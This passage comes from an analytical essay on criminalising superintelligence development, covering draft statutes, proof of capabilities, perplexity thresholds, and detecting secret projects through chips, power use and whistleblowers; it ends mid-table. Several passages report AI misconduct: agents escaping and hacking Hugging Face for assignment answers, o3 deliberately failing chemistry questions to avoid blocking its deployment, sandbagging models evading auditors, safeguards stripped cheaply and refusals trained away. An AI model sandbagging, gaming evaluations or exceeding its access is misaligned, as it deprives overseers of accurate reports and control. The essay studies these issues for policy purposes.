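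How intrusive a ban must be also depends on how long it has to last. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous systems for at least a few years, mainly by controlling chips. A ban that lasted for decades would have to control research as well. Making sure nobody anywhere was doing the forbidden research would take surveillance he calls "extremely scary in itself".

Supporters can reply that an unrestricted race also concentrates power, in whichever company or government wins it. Carlsmith accepts this, and suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving the controls an expiry date. A criminal ban could also be far less intrusive than MIRI's treaty, since police who wait for a tip-off don't need cameras in every data centre. But they would miss more violations, and supporters say a ban must catch every one, so a ban that threatens liberty less may also give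 less protection from superintelligence.

### Making society harder to hurt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They think AI will transform society and keep improving quickly, but that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

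Their remedy is to reform institutions and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand accidents and attacks and recover from them. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. The British government's cyber programme is a good example. In two pilots, officials used AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, according to Narayan. Those repairs help whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI agent, and officials could make them without first settling whether superintelligence was possible.

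Resilience works less well against a system that could defeat the police and the armed forces, because society can recover only if enough of it survives the first attack. The gap between AI's progress on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones isn't very reassuring either. It is easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked, so hacking should be one of the skills that AI learns fastest. A government could both strengthen its defences and ban superintelligence, so resilience is an alternative to a ban mainly for people who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon.

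### Driving the work underground

Someone who expects superintelligence soon might still oppose prison sentences. Today, an engineer at Larkfield who finds that the model can break into a bank has good reasons to tell colleagues and perhaps publish the result. Under ControlAI's draft, that result could be evidence that the managers were reckless, so the company's lawyers might advise it to run fewer tests and write less down. Anyone who suspected a crime and kept working could also be guilty, so the most careful engineers might quit, leaving the work to careless ones.

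The draft addresses some of this. Failing to consider the risk properly also counts as recklessness, and the self-reporting scheme would protect some people who disclosed accidents. Under these rules a company should gain nothing by staying ignorant, but prosecutors would have to show what it would have learned from a test it never ran.

The ban could also hinder safety research. Researchers sometimes give a model a dangerous skill on purpose to test whether their safeguards can contain it. If the skill is hacking, section 7 appears to forbid the work. Parliament could exempt safety research, but other companies would then have a reason to describe their ordinary work as safety research.

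Prison sentences could deter more attempts to build superintelligence than fines do and still make a successful violation more likely, if the remaining projects hide better. To apply the earlier calculation of yearly risk, suppose that without a law there would be one attempt a year on average. If fines deter 80 percent of attempts and the authorities stop 80 percent of the rest, the yearly risk of a successful violation is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Prison sentences might deter 90 percent of attempts, leaving half as many as fines would. But if those projects hide so well that the authorities stop only half of them, the risk rises to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percent.

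These numbers are invented, and they leave out the strong reply that secrecy makes a project worse at building things. A secret laboratory can't advertise jobs, openly raise billions from investors or rent a large data centre under its own name. Carlsmith thinks a government that seriously enforces a ban on some kind of research within its borders usually deters most of it, although he expects stronger incentives for black-market AI than for other forbidden research. The reply also gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

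Licensing would avoid some of these problems, since a company would have to disclose its work to get permission. Carlsmith favours making it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that a project meets clear safety standards. The law would still need a penalty for companies that went ahead without approval, but the first penalty could be closing the project, with prison reserved for people who lied to the inspectors.

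### If other countries ignore the ban

A country that obeys a ban might lose its lead to one that doesn't. Carlsmith takes this risk seriously, especially if a democracy stops and an authoritarian state carries on, because the winner might achieve permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have often been too reluctant to admit the risk.

He also argues that racing isn't always the rational choice. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence faces a 50 percent chance of causing extinction, and the chance is 60 percent if its rival gets there first. If both hold back, the chance falls to 10 percent. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at zero. If both race, each is equally likely to win. The expected values for the country are then:

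| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 63 | 16 |
| **Country races** | 50 | 33 |

Each country does best by doing what its rival does, so each has a reason to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. A domestic ban could help create that trust. But this reasoning depends on both governments believing that the danger is large. If a government valued a safe win at 100 and extinction at 0, and put the risk of extinction from its own project at 5 percent, it would value winning the race at 95. That is more than it could get from any shared future, so it would race whatever its rival did.

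Supporters of early action also hope that other countries would copy a good law. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January (Parallel Parliament, 2026), a peer recalled the Warnock committee on fertility treatment. In 1984 the committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, when nobody could keep one alive in a laboratory for nearly that long. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, and many other countries adopted it. British embryo research continued under licence, which shows that criminal penalties need not ruin a field. But scientists had little to gain from experimenting beyond 14 days, whereas a country that broke a ban on superintelligence might expect to dominate the world.

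## Can a forbidden ability be defined and proved in court?

The 14-day limit on embryo research is easy to apply because laboratories only have to count days. Scientists know in advance when an experiment will become illegal, and a court can settle a dispute from the laboratory's records. Nobody can measure how far an AI system is from superintelligence in the same way. A ban therefore needs a definition that lets engineers tell beforehand whether a system would be illegal and lets prosecutors prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was.

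### What counts as superintelligence

ControlAI's draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, so the ban would cover a fairly narrow system that could disable those authorities, but not a system that did mathematics far better than any human and posed no threat to them.

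Larkfield's model, which can break into a simulated bank, almost certainly falls short of this. A model that could steal defence secrets without the intelligence services noticing is a harder case, because it would arguably "circumvent" one of the listed authorities. The draft doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one. No model of late 2026 comes close to defeating all four, but if one is enough, a prosecutor could at least make an argument against a very good hacking model.

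The definition also depends on how strong the authorities are. Suppose a model could shut down the police's computers in March, and the police fix the weakness in April. The model might count as superintelligence in March but not in April, though it hasn't changed. That makes some sense if the purpose is to protect the state, but a developer can't know how good the police's defences are, and the police wouldn't want to reveal that at a trial.

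Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September instead defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The leading models of late 2026 write software, prove theorems, translate and answer exam questions better than most people. If "human" means a typical adult, these models already meet the definition. If it means the best expert in each field, they meet that standard in some fields, and a court would have to decide how many fields make a broad range.

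The sponsors seem to have narrowed this definition before they introduced the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti and Roll Call both describe a system that exceeds human cognition, and neither mentions one that matches it. That moves the ban away from human-level AI but doesn't settle whose cognition the system has to exceed.

| Text | Forbidden or defined system | Would a leading model of late 2026 qualify? |
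|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft | Can seriously damage British security by defeating or evading state authorities | Probably not, though a very good hacking model is arguable |
| ControlAI's "kill switch" amendment | Can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Probably not, because it would need all three abilities |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | Yes, if "human" means a typical adult |
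| The American bill, as news reports describe it | Exceeds human cognition | Arguable |
| The American alternative test | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No model has shown this |

ControlAI suggested that its amendment could be the first legal definition of superintelligence. The draft statute also comes from ControlAI, yet a system could meet the definition in one but not the other.

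### Precursors that already exist

Both bills also forbid work on lesser abilities, which should be easier to prove. But the lists include much of what companies already do.

ControlAI's draft would require ministers to list four precursor skills: attacking computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. A system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use it "independently", without meaningful human direction. According to Axios, the OpenAI agents that escaped over the summer hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. OpenAI therefore already has models with the hacking skill. The draft would allow a system to have this skill but make it a crime to deliberately improve it.

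The money skill covers the ability to obtain assets "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", with no minimum amount. A trading program that adapts to the market and earns enough to rent a server meets this definition, so a hedge fund that improved it could face the same charge as a laboratory building superintelligence. The fund could reply that a precursor skill must also be a sign of approaching superintelligence, which better trading is not, but ministers would already have put the skill on the list. The clause on dangerous technology is similarly broad. It includes procuring unmanned systems that can cause physical harm, which, read literally, covers a shopping assistant that can order a large drone.

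The draft defines manipulation more carefully. The skill must extend to persuading people to do seriously harmful things, and it must not be materially limited by what those things are. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a study of crimes that AI agents might organise, describes a chatbot that encouraged a man who planned to kill the Queen in 2021. The chatbot told him the plan was "very wise", and according to Krook the judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason he acted. The chatbot would probably not qualify under the draft, because it encouraged a plan the man already had and nothing suggests that it could have talked people into seriously harmful acts of any kind.

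The British draft lists automated AI research as a separate item, covering almost every part of the work from choosing hypotheses to designing chips. A developer who approves every experiment beforehand would comply. But the draft doesn't define the "material stage" that a person has to approve, so a developer whose agents run forty experiments overnight, choosing each based on the results of the last, might not.

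The American list is broader still. Reason quotes the bill as defining a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by six examples, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's writer thinks people could argue about whether the doubled pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly", but that "automate" leaves less room for argument. A prosecutor would also have to show which model was responsible, because the bill forbids a system and METR's estimate was for a company.

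According to Roll Call, the list also includes the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A poker program beat professional players in 2019 by bluffing, so the bill would make it illegal unless the full wording is narrower than that description. Casar has pointed to the bill as a model for banning recursive self-improvement, but Reason notes that the term appears in the bill only once, without a definition.

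### How to prove something that doesn't exist yet

Better drafting could exclude hedge funds and poker programs from the ban, but it wouldn't solve the deeper problem of proof. A court normally learns what a system can do from someone who has tested it. Nobody can test a superintelligent system until someone builds one, and by then the ban has failed.

The British offence of intentional development doesn't require a finished system, so prosecutors could look at what the company was trying to do. Internal plans might prove intent, but the word "superintelligence" in a memo would be weak evidence. The president of the United States uses it for AI in general because, Roll Call reports, he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. A company could also argue that it had in mind a superintelligence that would design medicines and pose no threat to the police, and that it therefore never intended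 to build what the statute forbids.

The draft's recklessness offence is meant for cases like this, and section 8 makes part of it easier to prove. If the defendant's work has led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, or is "materially connected with" one, the court presumes a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. The prosecutor can then show that the model got better at hacking, for instance, which somebody can test before and after training, instead of having to prove how close the project was to superintelligence. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the defendant acted unreasonably.

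This cleverly replaces a question nobody can answer with one that experts often can. But nearly every new general-purpose model is better than the last at writing software, and therefore usually at hacking. The presumption would apply to most leading laboratories after most releases, even when the new model is nowhere near superintelligence. The verdict would then depend almost entirely on what a reasonable laboratory would have done.

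Krook discusses one possible standard from English negligence law, under which professionals are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, as long as the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. If criminal courts borrowed that approach, each company in a race could defend itself by showing that the others were doing the same thing. Krook thinks the defence would fail if the whole industry were behaving illogically, and points out that several AI chief executives have publicly warned that AI could end the world. A defendant could also cite the benefits of the work, because the draft rules them out as a defence only for intentional development. A jury could then ask whether a reasonable laboratory would have accepted a small risk for a new cancer drug.

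The presumption also creates a problem of hindsight, because the developer may learn of the improvement that triggers it only after training ends. The presumption is fair to a company that sees the result and starts another run, but less fair to one that didn't expect the result. In the second case, the court has to consider how foreseeable the risk was, but jurors who already know that the model learned to hack may find it hard to imagine not knowing.

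The draft explains that an improvement is "material" if a qualified expert would consider it meaningful, but this explanation applies only to the section on precautions, not to the presumption. The draft also doesn't specify whether a defendant can rebut the presumption, although the next subsection expressly allows contrary evidence about neglected precautions. Courts would probably let defendants rebut it, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows presumptions of guilt only within reasonable limits.

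### What a capability test can show

Passing a test is good evidence that a model has the ability being tested. An agent that breaks into a realistic simulated network without help can break into networks of that kind. The court still has to check how the agent passed. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for answers to an assignment, so a high mark would have been little evidence of the skill the assignment was meant to measure, though it would have been strong evidence that they could hack.

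A failed test is much weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a passed one, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a model fails all of 100 attempts to break into a network. If its true success rate were 3 percent and the attempts were independent, it would still have about a 5 percent chance (0.97^100) of failing every time, so the test doesn't comfortably exclude that rate. At that rate, a criminal who used the model for another 100 attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once.

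Measuring an improvement has the same difficulty. If one model breaks into 40 of 100 simulated networks and its successor breaks into 46, the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by luck, of about 7 points. The successor may therefore be no better. With 1,000 networks and the same success rates, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A company that wanted to avoid the presumption would have an incentive to run small tests.

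Larger samples don't help if the tests fail to bring out the model's full ability. A model that fails with a short instruction may succeed when somebody gives it better tools, more time or a little extra training. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. A regulator can act on that kind of uncertainty, but a criminal court would have to acquit because the ability had not been proved.

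Models may also deliberately score lower on tests than they could. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, not far below the study's human comparison group. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily underperform on it, but in experiments that OpenAI and Apollo Research published later that year, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes got chemistry questions wrong on purpose after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment.

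In the AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify the ones that did, but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the deceptive models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Extra training worked better, since a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the hidden ability, but such training sometimes improved honest models too. An expert witness could therefore show that a model had an ability after the extra training, but might struggle to show that it had the ability before.

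A defendant could claim that the prosecution's own experts had created the forbidden ability by modifying the system. Sanders and Casar's summary addresses this by covering systems that somebody could "easily" modify. In 2023, researchers removed the safeguards from one of Meta's open models for less than $200, which most courts would probably call easy. A month of specialised training would be less clear. The British draft's test is what a system is capable of, and it doesn't specify how much modification counts.

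These weaknesses mostly help defendants, since doubt about a test is reasonable doubt about guilt. Under a licensing system they would hurt developers, because a company that had to prove its model lacked an ability might never be able to. Prosecutors could avoid some of the argument about testing conditions by waiting for a real incident, but they would lose the advantage of acting early.

### One number in place of many tests

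On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. At Pachocki's suggestion, they proposed using a simpler measurement, perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time and gives each possible next piece a probability. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

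perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N))

A model that gives the right piece of text a probability of one in twenty every time has a perplexity of 20, as if guessing the roll of a twenty-sided die. A lower perplexity means better predictions. The pretraining loss that Pachocki suggested for pacing is the logarithm of perplexity.

A court would find perplexity attractive because inspectors could calculate it on a secret collection of text, using the same method for every company, and nobody would have to decide which skills were dangerous. Developers could also track it during training, much as embryologists track an embryo's age.

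Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models support the first objection, because their capability scores rose while their pretraining loss stayed nearly the same. Their extra ability came from reinforcement learning, which makes the last objection plausible too.

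A developer could game a perplexity test by flattening the model's probabilities before reporting them. For example, a piece of text the model had given 50 percent might be reported at 25 percent. If that happened at every step, perplexity would double from 2 to 4, but the model's first choices would not change. Inspectors could probably detect and reverse such a simple trick, but companies would have a strong incentive to find better ones.

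Perplexity also can't identify the point at which AI overtakes people, because language models have been better than humans at predicting text for years. The result also depends on the text, so a model might be over the limit on chemistry papers and under it on novels. Kaplan's alternative, testing finished models for ability, has all the weaknesses of capability tests, so his objections don't settle which measure is better for deciding when laboratories should slow down. His objections are more serious if perplexity defines a crime, because a defendant could go to prison over the choice of text. Perplexity might still be a useful sign that an inspector should look more closely.

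### Knowing in advance what is illegal

People should be able to find out what the law forbids before they act. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects this principle, and American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

The principle that crimes must be clearly defined doesn't require a numerical threshold. In 2004 the English Court of Appeal rejected two doctors' argument that gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain to be a crime, although juries have to decide for themselves what "gross" means. ControlAI's "reasonable person" standard is no vaguer. But jurors in a medical case can hear from many doctors about how to treat an infection, while no one has comparable experience of how to avoid building superintelligence.

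American law suggests how vague a definition can be before a court rejects it. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a definition of violent crime that covered any offence presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the typical version of an offence and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not object in general to judging whether a defendant's actual conduct created a substantial risk, which is roughly how the British recklessness test works. The American bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence looks more vulnerable than the British test, since it concerns what a characteristic might lead to in general. A court could still save the bill by relying on the six listed traits.

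ControlAI's draft would let ministers publish test methods and thresholds, which would give developers some warning. Test results would count as evidence of a material improvement but wouldn't be conclusive, so a company whose model stayed below every threshold could still be prosecuted. This would make the law harder to evade by training a model to score just below the thresholds, but also harder to obey, because developers couldn't be sure from the tests that they had complied.

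Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) shows how badly training can fit into criminal law. The bill would have made it a crime to "knowingly train" AI to do any of eight things, including encouraging suicide, but also providing emotional support, acting as a companion and simulating a human being. Each would have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee means 15 to 60 years in prison.

National Law Review's *Tennessee's AI Bill Would Criminalize the Training of AI Chatbots* (2026) objected that every major chatbot is meant to simulate human conversation. It added that the developer of a general model rarely controls how other companies adapt it, so making training the felony punishes the developer for uses that others chose. The bill forbade an ability that nearly every product had, but proving that ability in court would have been simple, since a juror could ask a chatbot for comfort and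 read the reply.

Legislators amended the bill to remove the felony and request a study instead, according to *Research Plan* (2026) from TACIR, the state's advisory commission on intergovernmental relations. Both chambers passed that version on 23 April, it became law on 22 May, and the commission must report by 31 January 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*. TACIR also reports that only one chatbot bill passed as a substantive rule that session, a ban on chatbots presenting themselves to the public as qualified mental health professionals. The original bill would have made it a felony to train AI to do something similar. This ban instead covers what the chatbot tells people, which is far easier to prove than what somebody trained it to do.

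### Liability without fault

Some lawyers would make convictions easier through strict liability, which removes the defendant's state of mind from the question.

Krook works through five scenarios in which an AI agent commits a crime, with four possible culprits in each: the user, the agent, the developer and any human helper. Of the 20 outcomes, only one makes somebody clearly liable. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine there is none. Those figures exaggerate the gap in liability a little, because they include the agents, which can't be guilty of anything. But developers usually escape liability, since they can argue that they did not foresee what the agent would do. Krook therefore wants strict liability for developers whose agents endanger society as a whole, as there is for chemical companies that pollute a river. The weakness, which Krook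 acknowledges, is that developers have tried for years, without success, to make safeguards that nobody can get around.

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, Hernández argues that liability should begin when a system gains a precursor capability, earlier than in pollution law, which acts once the chemicals are in the river. She cites product liability, American export controls and European data protection law, under which companies can be fined for poor security even if nobody intended a breach. These are good precedents for fines and damages but weaker ones for prison, because American export law reserves criminal penalties for wilful violations.

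English law sometimes imprisons people without proof of fault. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that two men were guilty of possessing a prohibited weapon, a stun gun that looked like a torch, even if they believed it was a torch. Supporters of a ban could argue for the same strict liability on the grounds that a superintelligent system is far more dangerous than a stun gun. Prosecutors would then not have to prove what the developer was thinking, but they would still have the harder task of proving what the system can do, which is not as simple as pressing the button on a stun gun.

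Strict liability would also give companies even more reason to avoid tests. If possessing a model that could hack were a strict liability crime, Larkfield's routine test would have produced all the evidence needed to convict the company. A strict rule would therefore need compulsory tests, or protection for companies that reported what they found.

ControlAI's draft comes close to strict liability for only one offence, neglecting prescribed precautions. The offence requires no guilty intention, but it allows a reasonable excuse and carries only a fine. This approach seems right for that offence because a court can determine from records whether Larkfield filtered hacking manuals out of its training data, without estimating how close anyone was to superintelligence.

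## Would a violation be found in time?

A court can check whether Larkfield filtered its training data only after somebody gives investigators a reason to ask for the records. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 27 specify no means of detection. Slow detection is often good enough for ordinary crimes, since arresting a burglar after three years can still discourage others. With superintelligence, the chance that the authorities discover a project before it succeeds matters more than the chance that they ever discover it.

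### A project with a deadline

Suppose Larkfield secretly sets out to build superintelligence. It spends 20 months hiring staff and buying chips through other companies, then trains the system for four months. Suppose also that the authorities have a 90 percent chance of discovering such a project within five years, with an equal chance of discovery in each month it stays hidden. They then need a month to confirm what is going on and shut it down.

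| Month | What Larkfield is doing | Chance that the authorities have discovered it | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hiring and buying chips | 32% | Stop the project before training starts |
| 20 | Starting to train | 54% | Stop the training a quarter of the way through |
| 23 | Starting the last month of training | 59% | Stop the training just before it finishes |
| 24 | Finishing | 60% | Try to contain the finished system |
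| 60 | Running the system, if anyone still controls it | 90% | Punish those responsible, if the courts still work |

The authorities will probably find the project eventually, but they have only a 59 percent chance of finding it in time. The earlier calculation of yearly risk assumed that they would stop 80 percent of undeterred attempts. If they stop only 59 percent, the yearly risk rises from 2 to about 4 percent.

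These numbers are invented, and a real project would be easier to notice at some stages than at others. But most of the opportunity to detect a project comes before training starts. Investigators who could notice only the training itself would have three months and an 11 percent chance of detecting it. This strengthens the case for making preparation a crime.

Delays can also be part of an agreement's design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) separates four moments: when a country applies a rule, when it commits itself to an account of what it did, when others can check that account, and when enforcement follows. The countries doing the checking want short gaps between these moments, but the country under inspection may prefer long ones because holding data back for a while eases its worries about leaking secrets. Harack and colleagues add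 that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. Arms-control treaties could tolerate that because a country would gain little by hiding a few extra missiles, but a ban on superintelligence has less room for error.

### Finding the chips

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Such a site needs large transmission lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Putting it inside a mountain would not help much, because even 10,000 chips running on diesel generators would need about a tanker of fuel a day. The supplement argues that states could find and monitor every relevant site as long as a leading model takes more than 100,000 chips to train.

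*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers violations that take fewer chips than that. It concludes that outsiders could still find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, provided nobody was trying to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

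The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single test, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but some violators would hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they thought the larger ones would be hard to hide.

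At full speed, 10,000 H100s take about four months to perform 10^26 operations. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the same result would take about 1,700 chips after one year, 280 after two and 46 after three. Within the first year, the violator's site would therefore become too small for satellites to find reliably, and after three years it would fill less than half a container.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its destination. The advantage over searching grows as violations get smaller, because inspectors can follow a chip whether it ends up in a group of ten thousand or of ten. Tracking also helps against a violator who spreads one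 training run over many sites.

Its main weakness is the chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a million chips would be enough for a hundred projects of 10,000 chips each, or more than 20,000 projects of 46.

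### Watching what the chips do

Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its owner uses it for, but its electricity use can provide a clue. Training repeats the same steps many thousands of times, so the chips' power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm even when the operator tries to disguise it. The program caught most disguised runs within a day. With the best disguise, about one run in seven was undetected after a day, but the operator needed 93 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

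Detecting a run within a day would leave time to act if training takes four months. However, the method needs a meter at the site, which a hidden data centre won't have. It also detects training of any kind, so inspectors would still have to find out whether a run was training a superintelligence or a better translation tool.

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of checks, each of which could in principle expose a violation without help from the rest. Three are technical and need a lot more development: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that they probably could after five years of serious effort.

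If the compute needed for a given result fell sixfold each year, it would fall nearly 8,000-fold in five years. Harack and colleagues tried to allow for this by assuming that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small data centres. But a verification system still has to find small data centres before it can cover them.

According to Baker and colleagues, a monitoring system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a sensible violator will choose the route least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch 99 percent of violations at declared data centres but only 30 percent at hidden ones, violators will build hidden ones, and inspectors will catch only 30 percent of violations overall.

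Monitoring could still help by making violations expensive. Suppose the aim is to make a secret project cost a hundred times as much as an open one, which would put it beyond almost every company. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a secret project would cost only what an open one did at the start after about two and a half years. At the threefold rate that MIRI's treaty assumes, this would take a little over four years. The best disguise for power use less than doubles the compute needed, and progress at the sixfold rate would offset that in under five months.

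Baker and colleagues accept that preventing violations indefinitely is "likely unviable" for this reason. They would use the delay to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Like other plans that rely on resilience, this one is better suited to defending against hacking than against superintelligence.

Research is even harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the improved algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these algorithms took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, and Scher considers groups of chips that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, which would make the team easier to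 find.

### The people who know

Staff can reveal a secret project however few chips it uses. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but that their success depends on how many people are involved in a project and how loyal those people are. If 200 people know what a project is for, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87 percent. With ten people, it is about 10 percent.

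Governments can encourage people to report violations. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, and undercover agents could pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who wanted to join. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so intelligence agencies could plausibly notice if a group of the best ones stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

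The 87 percent figure assumes that people decide independently, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows how wrong that assumption can be. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on it. If each had independently had even a 1 percent chance a year of telling the outside world, the secret would have lasted a few days.

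The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for more than 14 years. The convention provided for no routine inspections. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials publicly raised their suspicions the next year but could not prove them. Matthew Meselson, who later worked on a draft convention against biological and chemical weapons, at first found the meat story plausible. He then led the research, published in 1994, that traced the deaths to the laboratory.

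The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed.

Soviet scientists could not easily travel, and they risked their lives by talking. Engineers in London or California can phone a journalist, so a company there would probably have much more trouble keeping a secret, though a project protected by a secretive government might not. The Soviet case also suggests that suspicion alone achieves little. Western governments had a mass death to investigate in 1979, but they were not convinced of how large the programme was until a defector told them ten years later.

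Far fewer people were involved when He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for it. He began recruiting couples in 2017, and twin girls were born in October 2018. The public found out on 25 November 2018, when *MIT Technology Review* reported on the experiment after finding documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He had registered the experiment himself and was preparing to announce his success. A company that wanted to keep its AI system secret would leave fewer clues than he did.

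Some scientists abroad had known for months. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and told He Jiankui that he disapproved, but he did not alert the authorities. It was too late to prevent that pregnancy, but a report could still have prevented others. Outsiders who learn of a violation are therefore useful only if they know whom to tell and think reporting it is their job.

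A future project might also have fewer human staff. Scher expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of the research by the time an international agreement takes effect. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate such an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely hard for more capable ones. A violator could also try to train the refusal away.

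### What British investigators could do

ControlAI's draft law relies heavily on people who already have information. Anyone who supplies AI computing power in Britain would have to tell the Home Secretary if they knew or suspected that a customer was using it for an offence. This duty would help if Larkfield rented its chips, but not if it owned them.

Section 23, which creates the self-reporting scheme for accidents, would also reduce the liability of people who help expose someone else's offence, if they come forward before they are under investigation themselves. Competition authorities make similar offers to break up price-fixing cartels, because each member must worry that another will confess first.

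Section 24 protects whistleblowers with anonymous reporting channels, criminal penalties for retaliation, and immunity for those who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. But the immunity is carelessly drafted. It applies to prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the bill, while the main development offences are in Part 2 and the ban on automated research is in Part 3. Prosecutors would probably charge an engineer under section 22, which makes participants liable for their company's offence. That section is in Part 4, so the immunity might still apply, but an engineer who could face a life sentence would want more certainty before coming forward.

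The two schemes could also arrive late, because the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law but ministers would have six months to create the schemes. The section doesn't mention rewards for whistleblowers. Under the American securities rules, a whistleblower would receive between £100 million and £300 million if a court fined a company £1 billion.

Once ministers have some information, the draft lets them act on it quickly:

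| Section | Power | What ministers need first |
|---|---|---|
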